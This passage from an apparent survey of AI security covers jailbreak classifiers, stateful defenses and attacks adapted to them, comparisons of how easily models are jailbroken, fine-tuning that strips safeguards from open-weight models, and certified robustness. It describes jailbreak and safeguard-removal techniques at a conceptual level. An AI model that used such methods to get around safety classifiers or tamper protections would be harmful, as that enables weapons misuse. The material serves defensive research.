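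The next round of attacks exploited the fact that the classifiers judged prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in a disguised form that made little sense without the prompt. They responded with an "exchange classifier," which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the classifiers about 50 percent more expensive to run, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to use it less.

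In the final version, a linear probe checks every conversation first. The probe applies a simple formula to the model's internal activity, which the system has already computed to write the answer, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

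| Version | Red-team attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

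The fall in cost is clear, and it matters for security because a company is more likely to keep a cheap defense switched on. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest version's rate, testers would find about 3.7 serious breaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The questions and prizes also changed between some of the tests.

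The zeros apply only to bounty program participants. Expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The final version withstood 1,736 hours of human red teaming, which supports the claim that a universal jailbreak is hard for people to find in about that much time.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues ran a difficult science test using two attacks of the kind that got past the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with the other. A company shouldn't rely on this effect, because it varies so much between attacks and because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

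### Monitoring sequences of queries

Automated attackers have since evaded even the strongest deployed classifiers, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026). These attackers improve a prompt through thousands of small changes, guided by the system's responses. Most deployed classifiers are stateless, meaning they judge each query separately, so they can block thousands of failed attempts without connecting them.

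A stateful defense keeps a record of past queries. This is easier for a hosted system because attackers have to practice on the company's computers, where each failed attempt leaves evidence. An attacker who has a copy of the model can practice without leaving the company any evidence.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a defense that groups queries with similar meanings into clusters. When a cluster has five members, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether they look like an attack. If it decides they do, the system refuses every later query that falls into that cluster. The attacker then gets only refusals and can no longer tell which changes help.

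Sabolić and colleagues ran two automated attacks with 35 harmful requests. They counted a success when the defense let through a prompt containing the full request. The table compares the stateless classifier with the stateful defense, first against the original attacks and then against versions adapted to it.

| Attack | Stateless classifier | Stateful defense | Stateful defense, adapted attacks |
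|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The near-zero rates lasted only until somebody designed an attack for the new defense, as with the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. The stateful defense has to group an attacker's queries together, identify the group as an attack, and avoid blocking harmless users. Sabolić and colleagues designed one attack against each requirement. The first two produced the results in the last column, and the third is meant to make the defense refuse so many ordinary requests that the company switches it off.

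Several choices in the experiment favored the attacker. The defender had no information about accounts, while the attacker could spread queries over as many accounts as needed. For one of the adapted attacks, the attacker also knew the defender's exact settings for grouping queries. A real company can use payment details, the timing of requests and the age of an account, and it can ban users as well as block prompts. But the tests of attack success included no harmless traffic, and it may be harder to detect an attack among millions of ordinary conversations.

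The finding therefore applies to defenses that link queries only by meaning. Sabolić and colleagues note that other ways of linking them may have different weaknesses. The stateful defense still added work for the attacker, who had to prepare for the grouping as well as the classifier. Whether this is enough depends on whether the company uses the extra time to find the attacker.

### How deployed systems compare

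Companies usually report on their defenses using their own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a comparison of leading models from four companies under nearly identical conditions. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

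| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each field had 72 requests. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. Attacks that passed went on to 24 new requests, then the full set.

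Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks reached the threshold in any field. The models may still have answered some harmful requests, because an attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a field, or 69 percent, would not have counted. The automatic graders also missed about 24 percent of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, though they rarely marked an unsuccessful answer as successful. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference as large as 385 to 0.

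A more serious limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust a prompt in response to the target, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The expert also chose combinations that tend to work in general and didn't tailor them to any one model. The results are strong evidence that two of the systems were weak, since someone with no special knowledge of them could have broken them for under $300. They are much weaker evidence of how the other two would withstand a determined attacker.

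The $14,000 figure has the same limit. It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools, not an estimate of the cost by other means. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety." Even if $14,000 were the true price, a criminal group or a government could easily pay it.

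These results are also specific to the versions and weeks tested. Timm and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three models in the week of July 13. A company can change a hosted system's filters without renaming the model, so the same name may refer to a different defense a month later. New versions also don't always improve in every field. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was as weak or weaker in the other four fields.

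Such comparisons can quickly go out of date. In a separate ranking in July, the security company F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16. F5 Labs' current *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page gives the newer Grok 4.7 a score of 93 as well. F5 Labs and FAR.AI use different tests, so this score doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would have withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

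Tests by human experts are less reassuring about the stronger systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at a FAR.AI event, Davies reported that testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried, but that for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in safeguards.

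How much those extra hours protect a system depends on how fast the company responds. In the exposure-window model from the previous section, if a company takes 24 hours to fix each jailbreak, its system would be open 99 percent of the time when attackers need 10 minutes, and still 77 percent of the time when they need 7 hours. If the company takes one hour, the same change would reduce the figure from 86 percent to 12.5 percent. Stronger filters and faster fixes together therefore protect a system more than either does alone.

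To fix problems quickly, a company has to know what is happening on its system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of monitoring, incident response, and safeguards that block misuse. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. Wide coverage gives the company more chances to notice a new jailbreak, but it doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, because a monitor that checks every conversation can still miss a well-disguised jailbreak.

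A company that detects and fixes jailbreaks quickly protects only its own model. Someone who wants help with a weapon may not care which model provides it. An attacker refused by Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 could have turned to Grok 4.5. If the second model is equally capable and much easier to jailbreak, the first company's defense may do little to reduce overall harm beyond delaying the attacker.

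## Releases that cannot be changed afterward

A company that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download has made its last move. People can keep their copies and pass them on whatever the company does later, so it cannot protect those copies with the rapid response that can protect a hosted model. In the exposure-window model, the fix time *D* is infinite. Once somebody finds a working bypass, every existing copy stays vulnerable to it. The company can only try to make the bypass slow or expensive to find and use.

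People who alter their photos or artwork before posting, so that AI models can't learn from them, face a similar problem because they can't change the copies that others have already collected.

### Published weights and hosted copies

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters that came with it or fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope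 to make undoing them laborious.

DeepSeek has published DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also hosts it, and it can still patch the hosted version. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on attacks made through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2, worked unchanged 100 percent of the time.

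Struppek and colleagues present this as a danger of open releases, because nobody can patch the copies. However, they tested a service that DeepSeek controls, so their result mainly shows that a company able to move last may not do so. DeepSeek could block the jailbreak for its own customers, but every other company hosting the model would have to block it separately, and DeepSeek's block would not affect people running their own copies.

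A host can also add defenses around an open model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defense that adds safety instructions to each request and has the model reread its own answers for harm before releasing them. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 9.7 percent of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts per goal succeeded 45 percent of the time. A host can limit attempts and close accounts, but someone with a private copy has unlimited attempts and can leave out the extra layers. A claim about published weights therefore can't rely on those layers.

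### Safeguards against retraining

Some developers try to build the safeguard into the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with TAR, a form of adversarial training against changes to the weights instead of changes to the input. TAR starts with a model already trained to suppress dangerous knowledge. In each of 750 rounds, it simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, or small updates. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would recover less of the knowledge, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

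The threat model covers attackers who fine-tune the released model with limited computing power, for example for 500 steps. It excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes attackers with a large fraction of the original training budget, since they could train their own unprotected model.

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, where random guessing scores 25 percent. The fourth column is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the last column shows how TAR affected the model's accuracy in other subjects.

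| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With the best older method in the comparison, biosecurity accuracy climbed back to 61 percent after the attacks. TAR therefore looked like a large advance, although it lowered accuracy in other subjects by about 11 points on average.

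Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed and the third partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, and the best run of each recovered more than 60 percent accuracy. The best run is the relevant measure because an attacker whose first run fails can start another.

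The average also hid a weakness. Fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model takes less compute, and it largely broke TAR even in the TAR paper's own tests. It made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the paper's first version, so it had little effect on the average, but a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best.

TAR doesn't seem to have removed the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data chosen to contain none of the suppressed material, it regained most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. They suspect that TAR worked by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, and a small change to the training schedule overcame it.

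The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version claimed only "hundreds." The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the first claim more clearly than the second.

Attackers don't have to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a similar safeguard, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. One simple attack that involved no training raised the share of harmful requests that a SEAM model answered from at most 2 percent to between 73 and 96 percent, depending on the benchmark. TAR did better, at 26 to 62 percent. In these figures, an attack counts as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked. TAR's designers claimed robustness only to fine-tuning, so this result doesn't contradict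 them, but it shows that their claim left out an effective kind of attack.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *TamperBench*, covering nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses. They searched for the settings that made each attack most harmful without lowering the model's score on a general test by more than 10 percent. They rated how fully each model helped with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. The TAR defense lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18 percent on the general test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the original.

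A defense that fails against a strong attack can still support a more modest claim. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, it cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped another model much less. Booster might therefore help when a customer fine-tunes a model on carelessly chosen data, but no version of it kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

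### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set. Another version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents among these. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

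Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the missing knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened another safeguard, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing, even at ten thousand steps. That assumes the attacker has a suitable set of documents and knows how to fine-tune a model, which are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

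Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when given a research abstract containing the answer. Adding another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The weakness may matter little when the text is easy to find, since the attacker could read it without the model's help.

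Developers of biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open already filter out data on some viruses. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the loss. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took the most computing to restore, but still less than half a percent of its original training compute as estimated by a common rule of thumb. TAR's threat model excludes only attackers who can use a significant fraction of a model's original training compute.

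In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly paused to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Undoing the combination took 3 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing filtering alone in their smallest model and 20 times as much in their largest. Even the larger amount was only about 0.01 percent of the original training data.

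The table compares these attack budgets. The last two rows are from Glarou and Jaggi.

| Safeguard | Model | Budget that undid it | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Language, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 steps, best of five runs | Over 60% accuracy on biosecurity questions |
| Filtering | Language, 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens, under $100 | Knowledge of potentially dangerous biology |
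| Filtering | Protein, 3 billion | 12–20 hours on one H100 chip, $47–79 | Prediction of viral proteins |
| Filtering | Language, 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Prediction of medical text |
| Filtering and suppression | Language, 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Prediction of medical text |

The two token counts for filtering alone in language models differ by a factor of about 3,000, but the models, subjects and tests also differ. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, and used one learning rate for their attacks. Glarou and Jaggi measured when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, and let the attacker use whichever settings reached that level fastest. A token budget therefore means little unless the developer also states how the attacker trained and what counted as recovery.

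A developer also cannot infer durability from how much information the model has lost. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that two models can hold the same amount of information about a subject yet relearn it at very different speeds. They constructed a model that holds no information about the subject, by either of two measures, but relearns it in a single training step. A proof that relearning is slow would have to assume limits on how the attacker trains, which the developer cannot enforce after release.

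Filtering is still worthwhile. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that it remains the safer option while safeguards added after training are so weak, and the evidence supports that ranking. But with attacks requiring as little as the table shows, filtering would stop only attackers who lack the data or the skill.

### Altered photos and artwork

Tools such as Fawkes make small changes to a person's photos before they go online, so that a face-recognition model trained on them will fail to recognize the person in unaltered photos. Researchers call this data poisoning. The person is the attacker here, even though they are trying to protect themselves. They move first, like the websites that had to publish their CAPTCHAs before anyone trained a program to read them, and the company training the model moves last.

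In one test, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) cut a model's accuracy on people whose photos were protected to 8 percent. But that result applies only to the training methods tested, and a photo posted today will also have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet. *Data Leverage* (2020) had cautioned that technical progress might weaken this kind of protection.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined Fawkes, which had been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and LowKey, a similar tool. Both alter people's photos to thwart facial recognition. A company that knows about the tools can train its model to cope with the alterations, and one that doesn't can keep the photos until ordinary progress in computer vision makes the alterations useless. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be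 no "arms race," because a person can't update a photo that somebody has already collected.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that someone finds a way around a given alteration. A photo with that alteration has a 70 percent chance of still being protected after one year, but less than a 3 percent chance after ten. A better version of the tool helps only new photos, and the old ones may be enough to identify the person.

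Artists use similar tools to stop image generators from imitating their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested tools with millions of downloads. Easy, standard image-processing techniques such as upscaling greatly weakened the protection. The researchers concluded, partly from a user study, that an imitator could easily bypass every existing tool.

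Some developers have claimed less for their tools. *My Art My Choice* (2023) presents its tool as a stopgap until regulation catches up, and lets artists choose how strongly to alter each image. This aim is reasonable if the tool works for as long as the artist needs it. After a successful attack, a developer can release a stronger version for new work, but an imitator who has saved the artist's older pictures can still learn the style from those. The tools may still deter people who won't make any effort, though Hönig and colleagues found that getting around them takes very little effort.

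### Budgets and time limits

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims the way makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to a shop with an alarm, because the police may arrive within 15 minutes. Nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on a downloaded model or a saved photo. A claim about either has to specify a limit on the attacker's total resources and hold for as long as a successful attack would still do harm.

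*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives its results for hosted models in dollars, which is a good way to state an attacker's budget. A price alone isn't enough for a published model, though, because the price of an attack can fall after release. A company hosting a model can measure the price again next month and strengthen the defense if it has fallen, but the developer of a published model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, even if it measures the price again.

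A simple invented model shows how a budget turns into a duration. Suppose undoing a safeguard costs *C* dollars today, the attackers of concern will pay up to *B*, and the cost halves every *h* years. The safeguard then deters them for

$$T = h\,\log_2\frac{C}{B}$$

years. If *C* is $10,000, *B* is $100 and *h* is one year, it lasts about 6.6 years. Making the safeguard 20 times more expensive to undo, roughly what suppression added to filtering in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, would add only 4.3 years. A filter that costs less than $100 to reverse wouldn't deter these attackers at all if they had the data.

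The formula assumes that the cost falls smoothly, but a new attack can make it drop sharply and suddenly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release, and lists other kinds of tampering that developers should consider, such as editing a model or merging it with another. These tests can find the cheapest attack known on the release date but can't rule out a cheaper one a year later, so a developer whose robustness claim extends past that date needs a margin for undiscovered attacks.

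How long protection must last depends on the harm. A safeguard on one model loses most of its value once an equally capable model without it is available, which may happen within a year or two. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If nobody releases an unprotected equivalent, the safeguard must last as long as the knowledge is dangerous, which for a biological weapon could be decades. A photo may also need decades of protection, since it can help identify someone for much of their life.

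## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of, so an attacker limited to that set gains nothing by moving last. By contrast, a claim based on the easiest known attack can fail as soon as somebody finds an easier one.

### Every attack in a set

Let *F* be the whole defense, *x* an input and *S* the set of changes the attacker may make. A certificate for *x* proves that

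$$\forall\,\delta\in S:\quad F(x+\delta)=F(x)$$

where ∀ means "for every." A test with *n* attacks shows something much weaker:

$$F(x+\delta_i)=F(x)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n$$

where δᵢ is the change that attack number *i* produced.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² altered images, a number with 3,780 digits. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to hope that the attack finds any that the model misclassifies, whereas a proof has to cover them all.

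Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. If a model has a certified accuracy of 40 percent and the best attack leaves it with 55 percent, its true robust accuracy is between 40 and 55 percent.

Most certificates for images state a radius, which is a limit on the size of a change to the image. That size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius sound if no change within it alters the label, and complete if some change just beyond it does. A security claim needs only soundness, because a sound but incomplete radius understates the model's robustness.

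One way to get a sound radius is to limit how quickly the model's scores can change. Suppose a model scores an image 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog," and the gap between the scores can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. "Cat" then stays ahead for any change to the image smaller than 3/4. The limit of 4 is a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives a constant for the whole network, but it is often so large that the certified radius is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from layers that never increase distances.

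### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a certificate that works for any classifier *f*, however large. The method makes noisy copies of an image by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every color value, and the smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* gives most often to these copies. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the most common label should stay the same.

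For the proof, suppose *f* labels at least a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat," where *p* is more than 1/2. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Because nothing else about *f* is known, the proof must hold for the classifier that this shift harms most. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and assigns the label "dog" to every image on the side that δ points toward.

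For the "cat" side to contain a share *p* of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the image. Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The attack brings the center of the cloud closer to the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, so the share of "cat" labels falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

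"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above 1/2, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change 100 color values by 16 levels each, or all 150,528 values in an image 224 pixels square by less than half a level each. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from *p* and σ alone.

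### Confidence and accuracy

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. If about 90,300 copies get the label "cat," the program can report with that confidence that *p* is at least 0.9. The chance that it reports too large a radius is at most 0.1 percent, so a service that issued a million certificates would have to allow for up to 1,000 false ones.

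Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on *p* is only about 0.99993, so *R* can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. Labeling an image from 100 copies without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no label 12 percent of the time. An attacker can make this happen far more often with a change just inside the radius, so the certificate protects against a wrong label but doesn't ensure that the user gets a label at all.

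Noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. The table gives results from Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Results have improved since then. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares leading methods on ImageNet at two radii. The best, DensePure, cleans the noisy copies with an image-generating model. It certifies 67.0 percent of images at the smaller radius and 42.2 percent at the larger, compared with 45.0 and 28.0 percent for a smoothing method from 2020. But methods that use image generators are slow, and the paper's own method runs 9 to 12 times faster than they do. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions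 with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 and 72.3 percent accuracy without an attack.

Lipschitz certificates need no sampling, so they hold with certainty if the calculation is correct. They used to work only for small networks, but Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to networks with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz models.

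These are large gains, but even with the best result in the 2026 comparison, a third of the images have no certificate. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one of the uncertified ones.

### When the attacker chooses the set

A certificate's guarantee depends on the set of attacks it covers and on the order of "for every" and "there is" in its statement. In the two-filter game, for every type of spam there is a filter that stops it, but no single filter stops every type.

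*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, November 2026) studies this difference in control systems such as power grids. The defender chooses a safe region, a range of conditions that the controller should never let the system leave. The attacker sees the region and then chooses, within a budget, a set of possible disruptions, which an ordinary certificate would fix in advance.

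Write *x* for the system's current state, *u* for the controller's action, *a* for the attack together with any natural disturbance, *x*⁺ for the next state and *K* for the safe region. If ∃ means "there is," a designer can try to prove either of two statements about states *x* in *K*:

$$\forall x\;\forall a\;\exists u:\;x^{+}\in K\qquad\qquad \forall x\;\exists u\;\forall a:\;x^{+}\in K$$

On the left, the controller sees the attack before acting, so it can respond differently to each one. On the right, it sees only the current state, so it needs a single action that works against every attack. The statement on the right implies the one on the left, but not the reverse.

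Athanasopoulos and colleagues measure how far inside the region the controller can always keep the next state. In a simplified model of a grid's frequency, the best guaranteed margin is 0.64 if the controller observes the attack and 0.16 if it doesn't. At the frequency limits, these margins are about 0.13 and 0.03 hertz. Both are positive, so both designs get a certificate, but a designer who quoted the larger margin for a controller that can't observe attacks would overstate it fourfold. This mistake is easy to make when attacks falsify data, because the controller may be unable to tell false readings from true ones.

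The attacker in this example can divide the budget between frequency and power in infinitely many ways, but checking three of them is enough: no attack, everything on frequency, and everything on power. This is because the margin is a concave function of the division, and a concave function over a region with straight edges is always lowest at a corner. A finite list of attacks can therefore support a claim about every attack if a proof shows that the worst one is on the list, but lists of jailbreaks come with no such proof.

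The designer also cannot split the attacks into groups, find the best safe region against each group, and report the smallest of the resulting margins. This calculation implicitly lets the defender move last, when the defender actually has to commit to one region before the attacker picks a group. A region that works well against one group may work badly against another.

### Attacks outside the set

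Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made certified classifiers give images wrong labels with valid certificates. Their "Shadow Attack" makes smooth changes in brightness that look natural but are much larger than the certified radius. It searches for an altered image far enough inside the region for a wrong label that nearly all noisy copies of the image get that label too.

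Against randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average certified radii than ordinary images at all four noise levels tested (0.65 versus 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). On ImageNet, the altered images had about the same average radius as ordinary ones at the lowest noise level, but a smaller one at higher levels. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a defense that calculates how far a small change can spread through the network's layers. With the usual limit of about 3 percent per pixel, about 33 percent of altered images were certified with a wrong label, compared with about 28 percent of ordinary images certified with a correct label.

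All of these certificates were true. Each guaranteed that changes smaller than its radius wouldn't alter the label of the image the classifier received. If the attacker's change was smaller than the radius, the original image would have had the same label. But the classifier doesn't have the original, so it can't measure the attacker's change. A system that treats a large radius as a sign that an image is genuine is therefore relying on something the certificate doesn't prove.

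Certificates can also help an attacker, who can skip every change smaller than *R* and search just beyond it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that does this, and the median change it needs is more than 10 percent smaller than that of similar attacks. The guarantee still holds inside the radius, but the smallest attack outside it becomes easier to find.

The set can also be too large, so that it includes changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labelers to assign them a different class. Certified models provably kept the original label, which was now wrong. The proof was correct, but the designer had specified the wrong property to prove. For example, a digit classifier that ignores every change up to a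 certain size will also ignore a stroke within that size that turns one digit into another.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can systematically exploit the difference. Jin and colleagues then attacked a network that reads handwritten digits and found changes inside the certified radius that altered the label for up to 15 percent of images. They measured the size of each change with ordinary software, which also rounds. The attack succeeded less often under a stricter measurement, but a sound certificate would have allowed no successes.

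Subtracting a little from the radius doesn't reliably solve this, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues' attack still succeeded in some cases after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps upper and lower limits on every rounded number. Some errors are far larger. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network whose weights were so small that an earlier certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the output.

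How much this matters depends on who supplied the model. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a computer-checked proof. For three normally trained models, the false certificates Murray found had radii of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. Murray also searched ordinary test images at the usual radii and found no false certificates.

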